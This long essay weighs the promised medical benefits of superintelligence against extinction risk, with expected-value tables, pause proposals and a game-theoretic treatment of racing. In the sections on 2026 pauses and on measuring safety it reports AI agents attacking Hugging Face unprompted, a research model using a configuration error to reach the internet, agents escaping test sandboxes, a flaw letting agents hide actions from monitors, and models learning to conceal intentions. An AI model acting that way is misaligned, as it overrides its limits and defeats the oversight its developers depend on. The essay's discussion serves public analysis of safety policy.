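Emilia Javorsky, a physician who works at the Future of Life Institute, disputes the forecast. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that poor data, the complexity of the body, slow trials and bad incentives hold medicine back more than a lack of intelligence does. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has been flat for decades. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was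 20 per cent in 2011 and 21.9 per cent in 2025.

The figure for medical knowledge is weaker evidence than it looks, because more published findings don't necessarily mean more good ideas. Amodei could reply that hardly any of them are the kind of discovery he has in mind. The lack of growth in approvals is harder for him to explain away, since it suggests that something after the research stage limits how many treatments reach patients.

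A lack of data is one possible obstacle. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is often cited as an example of what AI can do for biology. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, it worked so well because scientists had spent decades building a public archive of clean records of real proteins, and already knew how to check an answer. Cancer is more than 200 diseases and has no such archive. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't follow a single tumour cell as it changes. A superintelligence could choose much better experiments than people do, but it would still have to wait for mice to grow and patients to relapse.

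The other candidate is the time that trials take. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies to Amodei's claim about one-year trials by separating a trial's chance of success from its speed. Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, shows the difference. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after the menopause, so drug companies can tell early which drugs are likely to work. About 84 per cent of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent for all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so each trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are left in late-stage trials.

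Amodei partly answers this, because he is imagining much better drugs. By the standard formula for such trials, testing a drug that prevents 90 per cent of fractures requires recording only about a fortieth as many fractures as testing one that prevents 30 per cent, so a very effective drug could pass its trials quickly. But however good the drug is, a one-year trial cannot detect a side effect that takes ten years to appear. The 1,400 years depend on a treatment for ageing, which would be the slowest kind to test. As Teslo points out, showing that such a treatment makes people live longer means following large numbers of them for decades.

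Doctors could shorten the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as a marker in the blood that predicts later illness. AI could help find these markers. But getting bone density accepted as a substitute for fractures took 12 years, mainly because rival companies held the data and none had much reason to pay for work that would benefit them all. Investors also prefer research that gives quick results. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers, where regulators usually accept early markers, attracted 112 per cent more private research money than solid tumours. If development is left to the market, AI might speed up cancer drugs first and drugs against ageing last.

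Slow trials delay the first cures more than they limit the eventual number. If discovery took three years and testing took seven, making discovery ten times faster would cut the total only from ten years to 7.3. After that, ten times as many treatments could arrive each year if companies tested them all. The drug industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Running ten times as many trials at today's prices would cost about $1.4 trillion a year.

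Some of the promised benefits outside medicine face different obstacles. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophy chapter drafted for the collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, points out that poverty and climate change persist partly because many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests, which a cleverer plan doesn't make them do. The chapter also doubts that anyone knows how to build a superintelligence with the right abilities for such problems. Those technical doubts rest on research up to 2024 and may soon be out of date. The point about cooperation should last longer, although cheap clean energy, for example, would make cooperation on the climate much easier.

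### AI-designed drugs in human trials

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which the agency should decide in early 2027. Even if the FDA approves it, people could dispute whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI must contribute.

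Approval comes at the end of a long process, so success rates in earlier trials may be more informative. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45 per cent of candidates from companies built around AI advance from the second of the three trial phases, where researchers look for signs that a drug works, compared with 29 per cent across the industry. It warns that the data are limited. If the improvement were real and AI changed nothing else, the share of all candidates that win approval would rise from about 12 per cent to about 19 per cent. That would spare patients and companies many failures, but it falls far short of a tenfold acceleration.

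Insilico Medicine's lung drug rentosertib offers early evidence on whether AI could help people live longer. The company used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. It later analysed blood samples from a 12-week trial with 42 patients using "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's biological age from proteins. NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging* reports that patients on the drug had estimated ages between 2.6 and 6.2 years younger than those on a placebo, depending on the clock. However, the trial was designed to test a lung treatment in ill patients, and scientists disagree about what the clocks measure. The effect was also strongest around the fourth week. A drug that slowed ageing should show more benefit over time, so the clocks may have picked up a temporary response to treatment instead.

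AI may also help with the trials themselves. BioinvestGPT, a Danish company, simulates trials on virtual patients, and in July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several real trials before the results came out. KSL reports that it got five of the first six right, including the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that Novartis had expected to be a great success. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in nine, so the record is promising but short. Reliable simulations would help with the stage that Javorsky says intelligence can't speed up, by letting companies drop hopeless drugs before thousands of people took them. The simulations would still need data from real trials.

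The consultancy McKinsey finds that spending on AI in drug development has so far concentrated on designing molecules, where the technology works best, rather than on proving that drugs work. Isomorphic Labs has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a human trial, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. According to Transformer, Amodei wrote in 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they haven't delivered on their big promises.

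This record doesn't refute his forecast, which covers only the period after powerful AI arrives. Work on zasocitinib and the other drugs now in late trials began with much weaker systems. Because drugs take years to develop and test, nobody can yet point to patients who are living longer because of AI-designed drugs. If he is right about a sudden acceleration, clinical data will be among the last evidence of it to appear.

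### Discoveries credited to AI

Laboratory results arrive sooner. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. Many drugs work by attaching to a target. Two outside laboratories ran the tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Some of the designs attached several times more tightly than the best previously published result, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. In a second experiment, Claude received a contract laboratory's raw files and a two-sentence prompt, and matched the laboratory's analysis of a compound within 23 minutes. Claude saved time on both tasks, and people can check the answers. The results don't show whether any of the proteins would be safe or useful in a patient.

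In September, Anthropic made the more ambitious claim that Claude, with only high-level direction from scientists, had discovered a new system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a vast DNA database for enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidates, and one agent noticed an odd repeating pattern next to the gene for one of them. Because CRISPR has a similar pattern, Amodei suggested that the system might be a new way to edit genes. Outside scientists called the finding interesting but preliminary. Anthropic has not established what the sequences do, and no journal has reviewed the work.

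Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They hadn't published, but they had shared drafts, data and key findings with Claude while using it for everyday work. He suspects that Anthropic trained later models on this material, though he accepts it could be a coincidence. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't see them and that it knew of no earlier publication. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, also mentions a patent that a company filed in 2023, covering enzymes Mestre had found. Patent applications usually become public after 18 months, so some information about the enzymes may have been available outside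 private chats.

If Claude had seen the answer, the episode is poor evidence that AI can make discoveries alone. If it hadn't, 950 agents found in 21 hours something that took a specialist much longer, which is the kind of speed-up Amodei predicts. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the agents' instructions and records. Either way, the result belongs to the earliest stage of research, and Mahajan argues in *AI After Drug Development* that even the supply of candidate drugs isn't what limits new treatments. He works for a company that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, so he has no obvious reason to play down what AI can do.

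### How much doubt the gamble can bear

Suppose the sceptics are mostly right, and a launch that doesn't kill everyone probably won't bring a very long life either. Let q be the chance that it does. If it doesn't, people live out the 40 years they would have had anyway. A launch that goes well is then worth

q × 1,400 + (1 − q) × 40

years. With q at 10 per cent, that comes to 176 years, and the cutoff is 1 − 40/176, or about 77 per cent. With q at only 1 per cent, it comes to 53.6 years, and the cutoff is still about 25 per cent.

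The table gives the cutoff for other cases. The third column discounts later years at 3 per cent, as Bostrom does in his middle case, and the last column replaces the 1,400 years with 60.

| Chance that the benefit arrives | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

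If future years aren't discounted, doubt about the benefits only slightly weakens the case for a launch. At a 10 per cent risk, the median in the AI Impacts survey, launching beats never launching as long as the chance of 1,400 years of life is better than about one in 300. Javorsky's arguments are good, but they can't rule out a chance that small.

That result depends as much on the method as on medicine. If 400 worlds each launched at a 25 per cent risk, with a 1 per cent chance of the long life if they survived, everyone would die in 100 of them, nothing would change in 297, and people would live for 1,400 years in three. This is a fair trade by average years lived, but few people would probably agree to it. Bostrom's own allowance for the diminishing value of extra years would cut the acceptable risk from 25 per cent to 11 per cent, and a discount rate of 3 per cent would cut it to less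 than 1 per cent. Whether Amodei or Javorsky is right therefore matters a great deal for anyone who discounts the future at ordinary rates.

A late benefit is also worth less than an early one. If the treatments took 20 years to develop and test after a launch, the undiscounted cutoff would fall only from 97 to 95 per cent, but the discounted one would fall from 44 to 21 per cent. The delay would hurt old people most. Bostrom argues that they have the most to gain from an early launch, but someone with eight years left would probably die before the trials finished, unless doctors offered the treatment before it was proven, which many dying patients would accept.

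These calculations hold the risk fixed while reducing the benefits, which may understate the case for launching. If Nielsen is right that cures and plagues come from the same knowledge, a system that couldn't master biology might be less dangerous. But a cure has to be safe, pass trials and reach billions of people, while a weapon doesn't have to be safe or win a regulator's approval. The bottlenecks Javorsky describes therefore hold back the benefits much more than the dangers.

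### Medicine without superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that superintelligence could do wonderful things, and would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built it, but they object to hurrying. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they respond to the charge that delay costs the lives of sick people who might have been cured. They say delay would cost those lives, except that a rushed superintelligence would kill the same people. A failed launch delivers none of the benefits, so the choice is between having them later and not having them at all.

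The strength of this reply to Bostrom depends on how likely failure is. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rushed launch would almost certainly kill everyone, and at a risk above 97 per cent a launch is not justified even in Bostrom's simplest model. At a risk of 20 per cent, a launch would spare the patients in four cases out of five, and a delay really would lead to deaths.

Their other argument, which applies at any level of risk, is that patients have better options, starting with gene therapy, cancer vaccines and other research that doesn't need superintelligence. Narrow AI, built for a particular scientific task, could speed up that research. Javorsky makes a similar case. She thinks existing tools already help find drugs, predict which will be toxic and run trials, and that the money should go to this work. The National Cancer Institute, which funds most basic cancer research in the United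 States, had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2025. Private investors were expected to spend 75 times as much on the race to superintelligence in 2026.

AlphaFold is the best evidence that narrow AI can deliver such benefits, since it solved a famous problem and can do little else. The protein designs are weaker evidence for this because they came from Claude, a general-purpose system, although The Next Web notes that Anthropic kept the work off its most capable model. So some medical benefits don't require the most powerful AI, let alone superintelligence, but they may require something broader than AlphaFold. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to avoid anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer. Strictly applied, that would rule out developing better versions of the general models behind some of this year's results. A less strict policy could allow them up to some limit, which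 it would have to specify.

Javorsky's argument also counts against this plan. If trials and incentives are what hold medicine back, narrow AI won't produce many extra cures until governments fix them. But she gives opponents of a launch a reason to think that reform could achieve a lot on its own. Teslo, for example, praises Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been told. People in the industry say that patients there get their first doses about twice as fast as in the United States.

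For people who will die before any of this helps, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend brain preservation. They think an AI that could offer immortality could "almost surely" revive someone from a well-preserved brain. Nobody has done anything like this, and the claim relies on the same faith in future technology that they criticise in others. But it is still a problem for supporters of a quick launch, because anyone who believes that superintelligence will conquer death should think revival at least possible. If revival worked for half of those who died during a wait, only half of those deaths would be permanent.

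### How little may be left to add

Only the benefits that superintelligence would bring beyond those of weaker AI and ordinary research can justify the risk of launching it. Amodei defines his "compressed century" as the progress that human biologists would have made anyway. On that definition, the added benefit is speed. The cures would eventually come without superintelligence, but many people alive today would have died by then.

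The value of speed depends on how long the slower route takes. Suppose superintelligence would immediately bring medicine that gives people 1,400 years of life, while weaker AI would bring the same medicine after 20 years, with no risk of killing everyone. Under Bostrom's assumption that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, about 39 per cent would die during the wait, and relying on weaker AI would give each person an expected 865 years. The highest risk at which launching superintelligence now is still worthwhile then falls from 97 per cent to 38 per cent. This cutoff would be 69 per cent for a 50-year wait and 21 per cent for a ten-year wait. At the actual present death rate of 0.75 per cent a year, the cutoff for a 20-year wait is about 13 per cent, or somewhat higher because the death rate will rise as today's population ages.

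Even a less dramatic benefit from weaker AI can change the best launch date. The next table shows the case where weaker AI only lengthens the average remaining life, starting now, while superintelligence still offers 1,400 years and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year.

| Remaining life without superintelligence | Cutoff, now or never | Launch threshold | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% |
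|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 97% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 years | 96% | 15% | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 80 years | 94% | 10% | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
| 200 years | 86% | 4% | 15.6 years | 24.3 years |

The values in the second column barely change, because even 200 years is a small part of 1,400. But the launch threshold falls by almost four fifths, because fewer people die in each year of waiting. Good ordinary medicine therefore makes superintelligence much less urgent but only slightly less attractive.

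Doubt about the benefits has the same effect. If remaining life stays at 40 years but a launch that goes well has only a 10 per cent chance of bringing the 1,400 years, the threshold falls from 19 to 15 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, and the best delay for a starting risk of 20 per cent rises from eight months to more than 13 years. Waiting may also reduce the doubt, as drugs designed by weaker AI succeed or fail in trials.

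Someone who is already dying gains least from any of this, but not everyone at risk wants to hurry. Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. According to Transformer, she wrote that she would wait longer for a cure if it meant approaching powerful AI more carefully, even if she lost her fertility as a result.

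## What delay buys and what it costs

Pierson's choice to wait makes sense only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. Most people in this dispute, including Yudkowsky and Soares, want superintelligence eventually, so the argument is about what each extra year changes. During a delay, people die whom superintelligence might have saved, but the probability of catastrophe may fall. The delay may also go wrong because developers carry on elsewhere or because it never ends.

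About 0.75 per cent of the people now alive die each year. Suppose a launch today carries a 20 per cent risk and success would bring Bostrom's 1,400 years of life. A one-year delay leaves people better off on average if it lowers the risk by at least about half a percentage point. A two-year delay must lower it by 1.1 points, and a ten-year delay by nearly 6. After about 30 years, or sooner because the death rate rises as today's population ages, even a perfectly safe launch could not make up for the deaths during the delay. People who give weight to future generations would accept much longer delays.

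Some ways a delay can fail lose far more expected life than others. Suppose a two-year delay is meant to cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent. If it works, it adds about 54 years to expected remaining life, and if researchers learn nothing, it subtracts about 15. The delay is then worth trying unless the chance of learning nothing is above 78 per cent. If failure means that a careless rival launches at a 30 per cent risk, the chance of failure has to stay below 26 per cent. If failure means that the delay lasts for ever and people live out their ordinary 40 years, it has to stay below 5 per cent. That last limit is so low because people are assumed to gain 1,400 years of life if superintelligence goes well. If they gained only 60, the limit would be about 35 per cent.

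### Four lengths of delay

Bostrom proposes the shortest and latest pause. He would hold the system back for some months or a few years once it exists, because he expects researchers to learn fastest when they can study it directly.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes slowing down sooner, for two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had told them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce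 the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI act as its makers intend.

Amodei does not want to halt training. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Bostrom would pause late for much the same reason, but Amodei thinks today's models are already worth studying.

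*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan involves a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries scaling up slowly and disclosing everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The delay is also meant to allow time to deal with job losses and concentrated power. Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year. If weaker AI brought medical progress on a similar scale, far fewer people would die during those ten years than the present death rate implies.

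Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date. Bostrom notes that they suggest having a team of genetically engineered geniuses help humanity eventually build superintelligence safely.

| Proposal | Length | When it starts | Main reason | Deaths at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | months to a few years | once the system exists | researchers learn most from the real system | 81 million in 1.3 years |
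| Amodei | one or two years | now | AI is speeding up AI research, and agents have attacked outsiders | 62 to 124 million |
| AI Futures Project | about ten years | as soon as governments agree | alignment and social preparation need many years | 620 million |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | no limit | now | a launch would almost certainly kill everyone | depends on the length |

The last column counts all deaths, including those that superintelligence would not have prevented.

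Developers could also base the length of a pause on test results. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that they test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if a model fails and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. Versions of the scheme range from a voluntary promise to a legal duty. Developers wouldn't have to guess an end date in advance, but somebody would have to judge the results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone can yet do so without contested judgement calls. Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

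### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

This year OpenAI gave the first example of what a leading company would do with a pause. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Its reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Sam Altman said the company had always intended to act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

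Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that engineers then isolated untrusted code, restricted network access and extended a monitoring system that is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI's research in 2025 also found that a model which knows about the monitoring can learn to hide its intentions.

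The August work left some gaps. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not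 verified this.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident led to the delay and that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety projects. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement and raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Having new shareholders evidently did not prevent a six-week delay, though they might object to a two-year one.

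Stopping one activity for six weeks delays dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because the rest of the research continues. Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next ones. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. These estimates are uncertain and come from the model of one group, which wants a far longer delay than Amodei does.

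If superintelligence could prevent every death, delaying it by three days would result in about 500,000 deaths. On the earlier assumptions, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about one in 20,000. A hundred engineers might well achieve that, but nobody can tell whether they would. Nor can anyone tell how much OpenAI's pauses lowered the risk. Its engineers found and repaired real faults within weeks, which counters the objection that companies would waste the time. But most of the repairs were to containment, and a superintelligence might escape any containment people could build. Finding many new flaws could mean that few are left, or that there are many more to find. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies.

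### If a rival will build it anyway

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. If such a rival will launch whatever anyone else does, people who hold back get the rival's launch instead of their 40 ordinary years. Suppose a careful developer has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, a careless one has a 30 per cent chance, and survivors would live another 1,400 years. The careful launch then gives people 1,120 expected years and the careless one 980, so the careful developer should go first, even at a risk that would be intolerable if nobody else were building anything.

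A country can justify going first on safety grounds only if its rival is really more dangerous and determined to go ahead. If the two are equally careful, going first doesn't improve anyone's chance of survival and only decides who is in control afterwards. The rival can make the same argument, and each country's hurry then gives the other a reason to hurry.

The argument instead supports an agreement to wait when neither country would gain by breaking it. Suppose two countries can each launch a superintelligence now, with a 20 per cent risk of killing the people of both, or wait two years, when the risk will be 10 per cent. Shared success is worth 100 to each country, sole control of superintelligence 110, and life under the other's control 60. If both wait, each can expect 0.9 × 100, or 90. A country that breaks the agreement and launches alone can expect 0.8 × 110, or 88. If they race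 with equal chances of winning, a successful launch is worth an average of 85 to each, so each can expect 0.8 × 85, or 68.

In this example, neither country gains by cheating if it trusts the other to wait. If it expects the other to launch, racing is better because waiting is worth only 48, which is why the AI Futures Project emphasises verification so heavily. Cheating becomes worthwhile if sole control is worth more than 112.5, or if leaders think two more years would lower the risk only to 15 per cent, since waiting would then be worth 85. Governments are therefore more likely to keep an agreement if they believe both that the danger is large and that time reduces it.

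Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. American companies should resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. Still, *How to pace the US frontier*, from his group, the AI Futures Project, argues that domestic regulation may be a good place to start.

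Amodei would combine a slowdown with measures to hold China back, including chip restrictions and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and the worry about China is manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), so Amodei's objection may be mostly to pausing alone. But he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and those reasons would count against a universal pause too.

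The first official reactions were discouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Chinese reaction is weak evidence of how China would respond to a treaty that bound both countries equally, because Amodei's plan openly aims to keep China behind. But among Amodei's rivals in the industry, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the September essay.

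### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the campaigners' later warnings may carry less weight. Something like this happened after the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. AI companies did not pause, and people worried about extinction came to be called "doomers", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Three years later Amodei and Altman, neither of whom had signed the letter, were calling for a slower pace, so the damage was not permanent.

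A pause might also move the work instead of stopping it. Companies could continue in secret or relocate to less cooperative countries. If governments exempted national security, development could pass to the military, with more emphasis on weapons, less public scrutiny and a greater danger of a coup. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which is critical of the pause idea, says that developers and security agencies in the United States are already drawing closer. It cites an executive order under which agencies set a classified threshold for the most advanced models, and developers can give the government confidential access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The disclosure rules in *Plan A* would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous project, but a government could still try to run one in secret.

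Bostrom also worries about an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that builds up while training is on hold. If chips and algorithms together doubled effective computing power every year, developers who stopped for five years could restart with 32 times as much. The systems they built could be much more capable than any that people had learned to handle. A slowdown largely avoids this because development continues in smaller steps, and caps on research computing would also slow improvements in algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban research into algorithms altogether, which deals with the overhang but restricts liberty much more.

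Bostrom also fears rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. Some of his opponents share this fear. One of them, thezvi, supports compulsory risk reports but can't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't easily game.

A temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban, which caused the largest loss in the earlier example. Bostrom therefore finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, since that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, and Lifland thinks the work needs many years. An international agreement long enough to satisfy Lifland is the kind of pause Bostrom considers most likely to become permanent. *Plan A* has a target date of 2040, which reduces this risk, although governments that still thought superintelligence too dangerous by then would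 presumably extend the deadline.

Several items on the list are political. A pause could cause a recession and make people fight over what is left. Campaigning for a pause could radicalise some supporters, increase competition between countries or lead AI companies to band together and play down the danger. The companies did roughly the opposite in 2026, though they were responding to attacks by their own systems as well as to campaigners. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research.

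He calls these failures plausible but gives no probabilities, so his list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. The two-year delay in the first example would still be worthwhile with a 3 per cent chance of a permanent ban but not with a 10 per cent chance, and nobody has a good estimate of which figure is closer to the truth.

### How fast safety improves

Amodei's year or two and Lifland's many years could both follow from the same estimate of how quickly researchers can make AI safer. Suppose that two years of work would halve the risk, from 20 to 10 per cent, which would fit Amodei's claim of a great reduction. That means removing about 29 per cent of the remaining risk each year. At that rate, cutting the risk from 20 to 1 per cent would take almost nine years, which is close to the decade in *Plan A*. Neither Amodei nor Lifland gives a rate, but they could agree on this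 one and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

In Bostrom's timing model, the best choice for people alive today would then be to wait about three years, or almost seven at the actual death rate. Both waits are longer than Amodei asks for. If safety work removed only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the best choice would be to launch at once. Most of the dispute about timing among people who count only those now alive therefore depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

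How much safety research reduces risk is hard to measure, partly because the systems keep changing. Models of delay assume that risk falls as research advances, but it can rise if developers make AI more capable during the same years. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that its own AI models would behave dangerously from "very low" to "low", despite its safety work. A useful study would track one fixed AI model through a year of safety work, then test how much of the improvement carries over to its successors.

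Even for a fixed model, serious failures are too rare for researchers to detect a modest trend. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its systems had broken into three organisations. If each break-in counts as one failure, another 141,000 runs without any would be reasonable evidence of progress, since an unchanged system would have no break-ins only 5 per cent of the time. But researchers would need about 700 failures a year, or more than 30 million runs at that rate, to distinguish a 10 per cent improvement from none. They could instead measure milder, more common misbehaviour, provided it rises and falls with the dangerous kind.

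Researchers would still need a way to estimate the chance of extinction from a rate of break-ins, and no tested method exists. They could at least predict, before training each new model, how often it will evade its controls, and let outside evaluators check the predictions. If those predictions kept failing for models only slightly more capable than their predecessors, there would be little reason to trust anyone's estimate for a superintelligence.

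## How companies, politicians and critics describe the benefits

Hardly anyone who argues publicly about superintelligence estimates both the probability of catastrophe and the expected gain in years of life. People say that AI will cure cancer, that delay kills or that their country must win the AI race. Each claim depends on answers to questions that anyone setting a limit on acceptable risk must also answer: what would happen without superintelligence, whose interests count, how to measure the benefit and which options are available.

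### Cures and abundance

Company executives cite cancer more often than any other disease. On 21 January 2025, Donald Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by several companies to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. At the launch, Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, described a blood test that would find a dangerous tumour and a vaccine tailored to it, which robots could make "in about 48 hours". LifeSiteNews' *AI CEO says Trump Stargate partnership could lead to personalized mRNA cancer* (2025) quotes him at length.

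Ellison's example compares a patient treated with today's medicine to one who has the vaccine. It leaves out the years of trials between making a first dose and showing that it works. The vaccine also doesn't obviously require superintelligence, since reading a tumour's genes and designing a molecule to match is a narrow task.

A cure for cancer alone would justify less risk than many people might suppose. Demographers have estimated that ending all cancer deaths would add about three years to life expectancy in the United States. If average remaining life rose from 40 years to 43, the risk cutoff would be 7 per cent, which is below the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey. The promise of a cancer cure probably persuades people because they hear "cancer" and think of disease in general.

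In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He also promises faster growth, "a world of abundance and empowerment" and a revival of democracy. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would bring everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. He added that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

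People who promise abundance usually measure the benefit in goods and services and assume that everybody gets some. They rarely say who would own the machines, or how much a rich person gains from getting richer. Rudolf and Florence, two writers on AI safety, report in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum that life satisfaction across 142 countries correlates at 0.79 with the logarithm of GDP per head. This supports the promise, but mostly for poor people, because on a logarithmic scale, going from $1,000 a year to $2,000 adds as much satisfaction as going from $50,000 to $100,000.

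### Delay kills

*Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (Center for Humane Technology, 2026) describes and rejects the argument that if superintelligence would cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is letting patients die, and the greatest danger is going too slowly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a blunter version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, writing that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths which AI could have prevented were "a form of murder".

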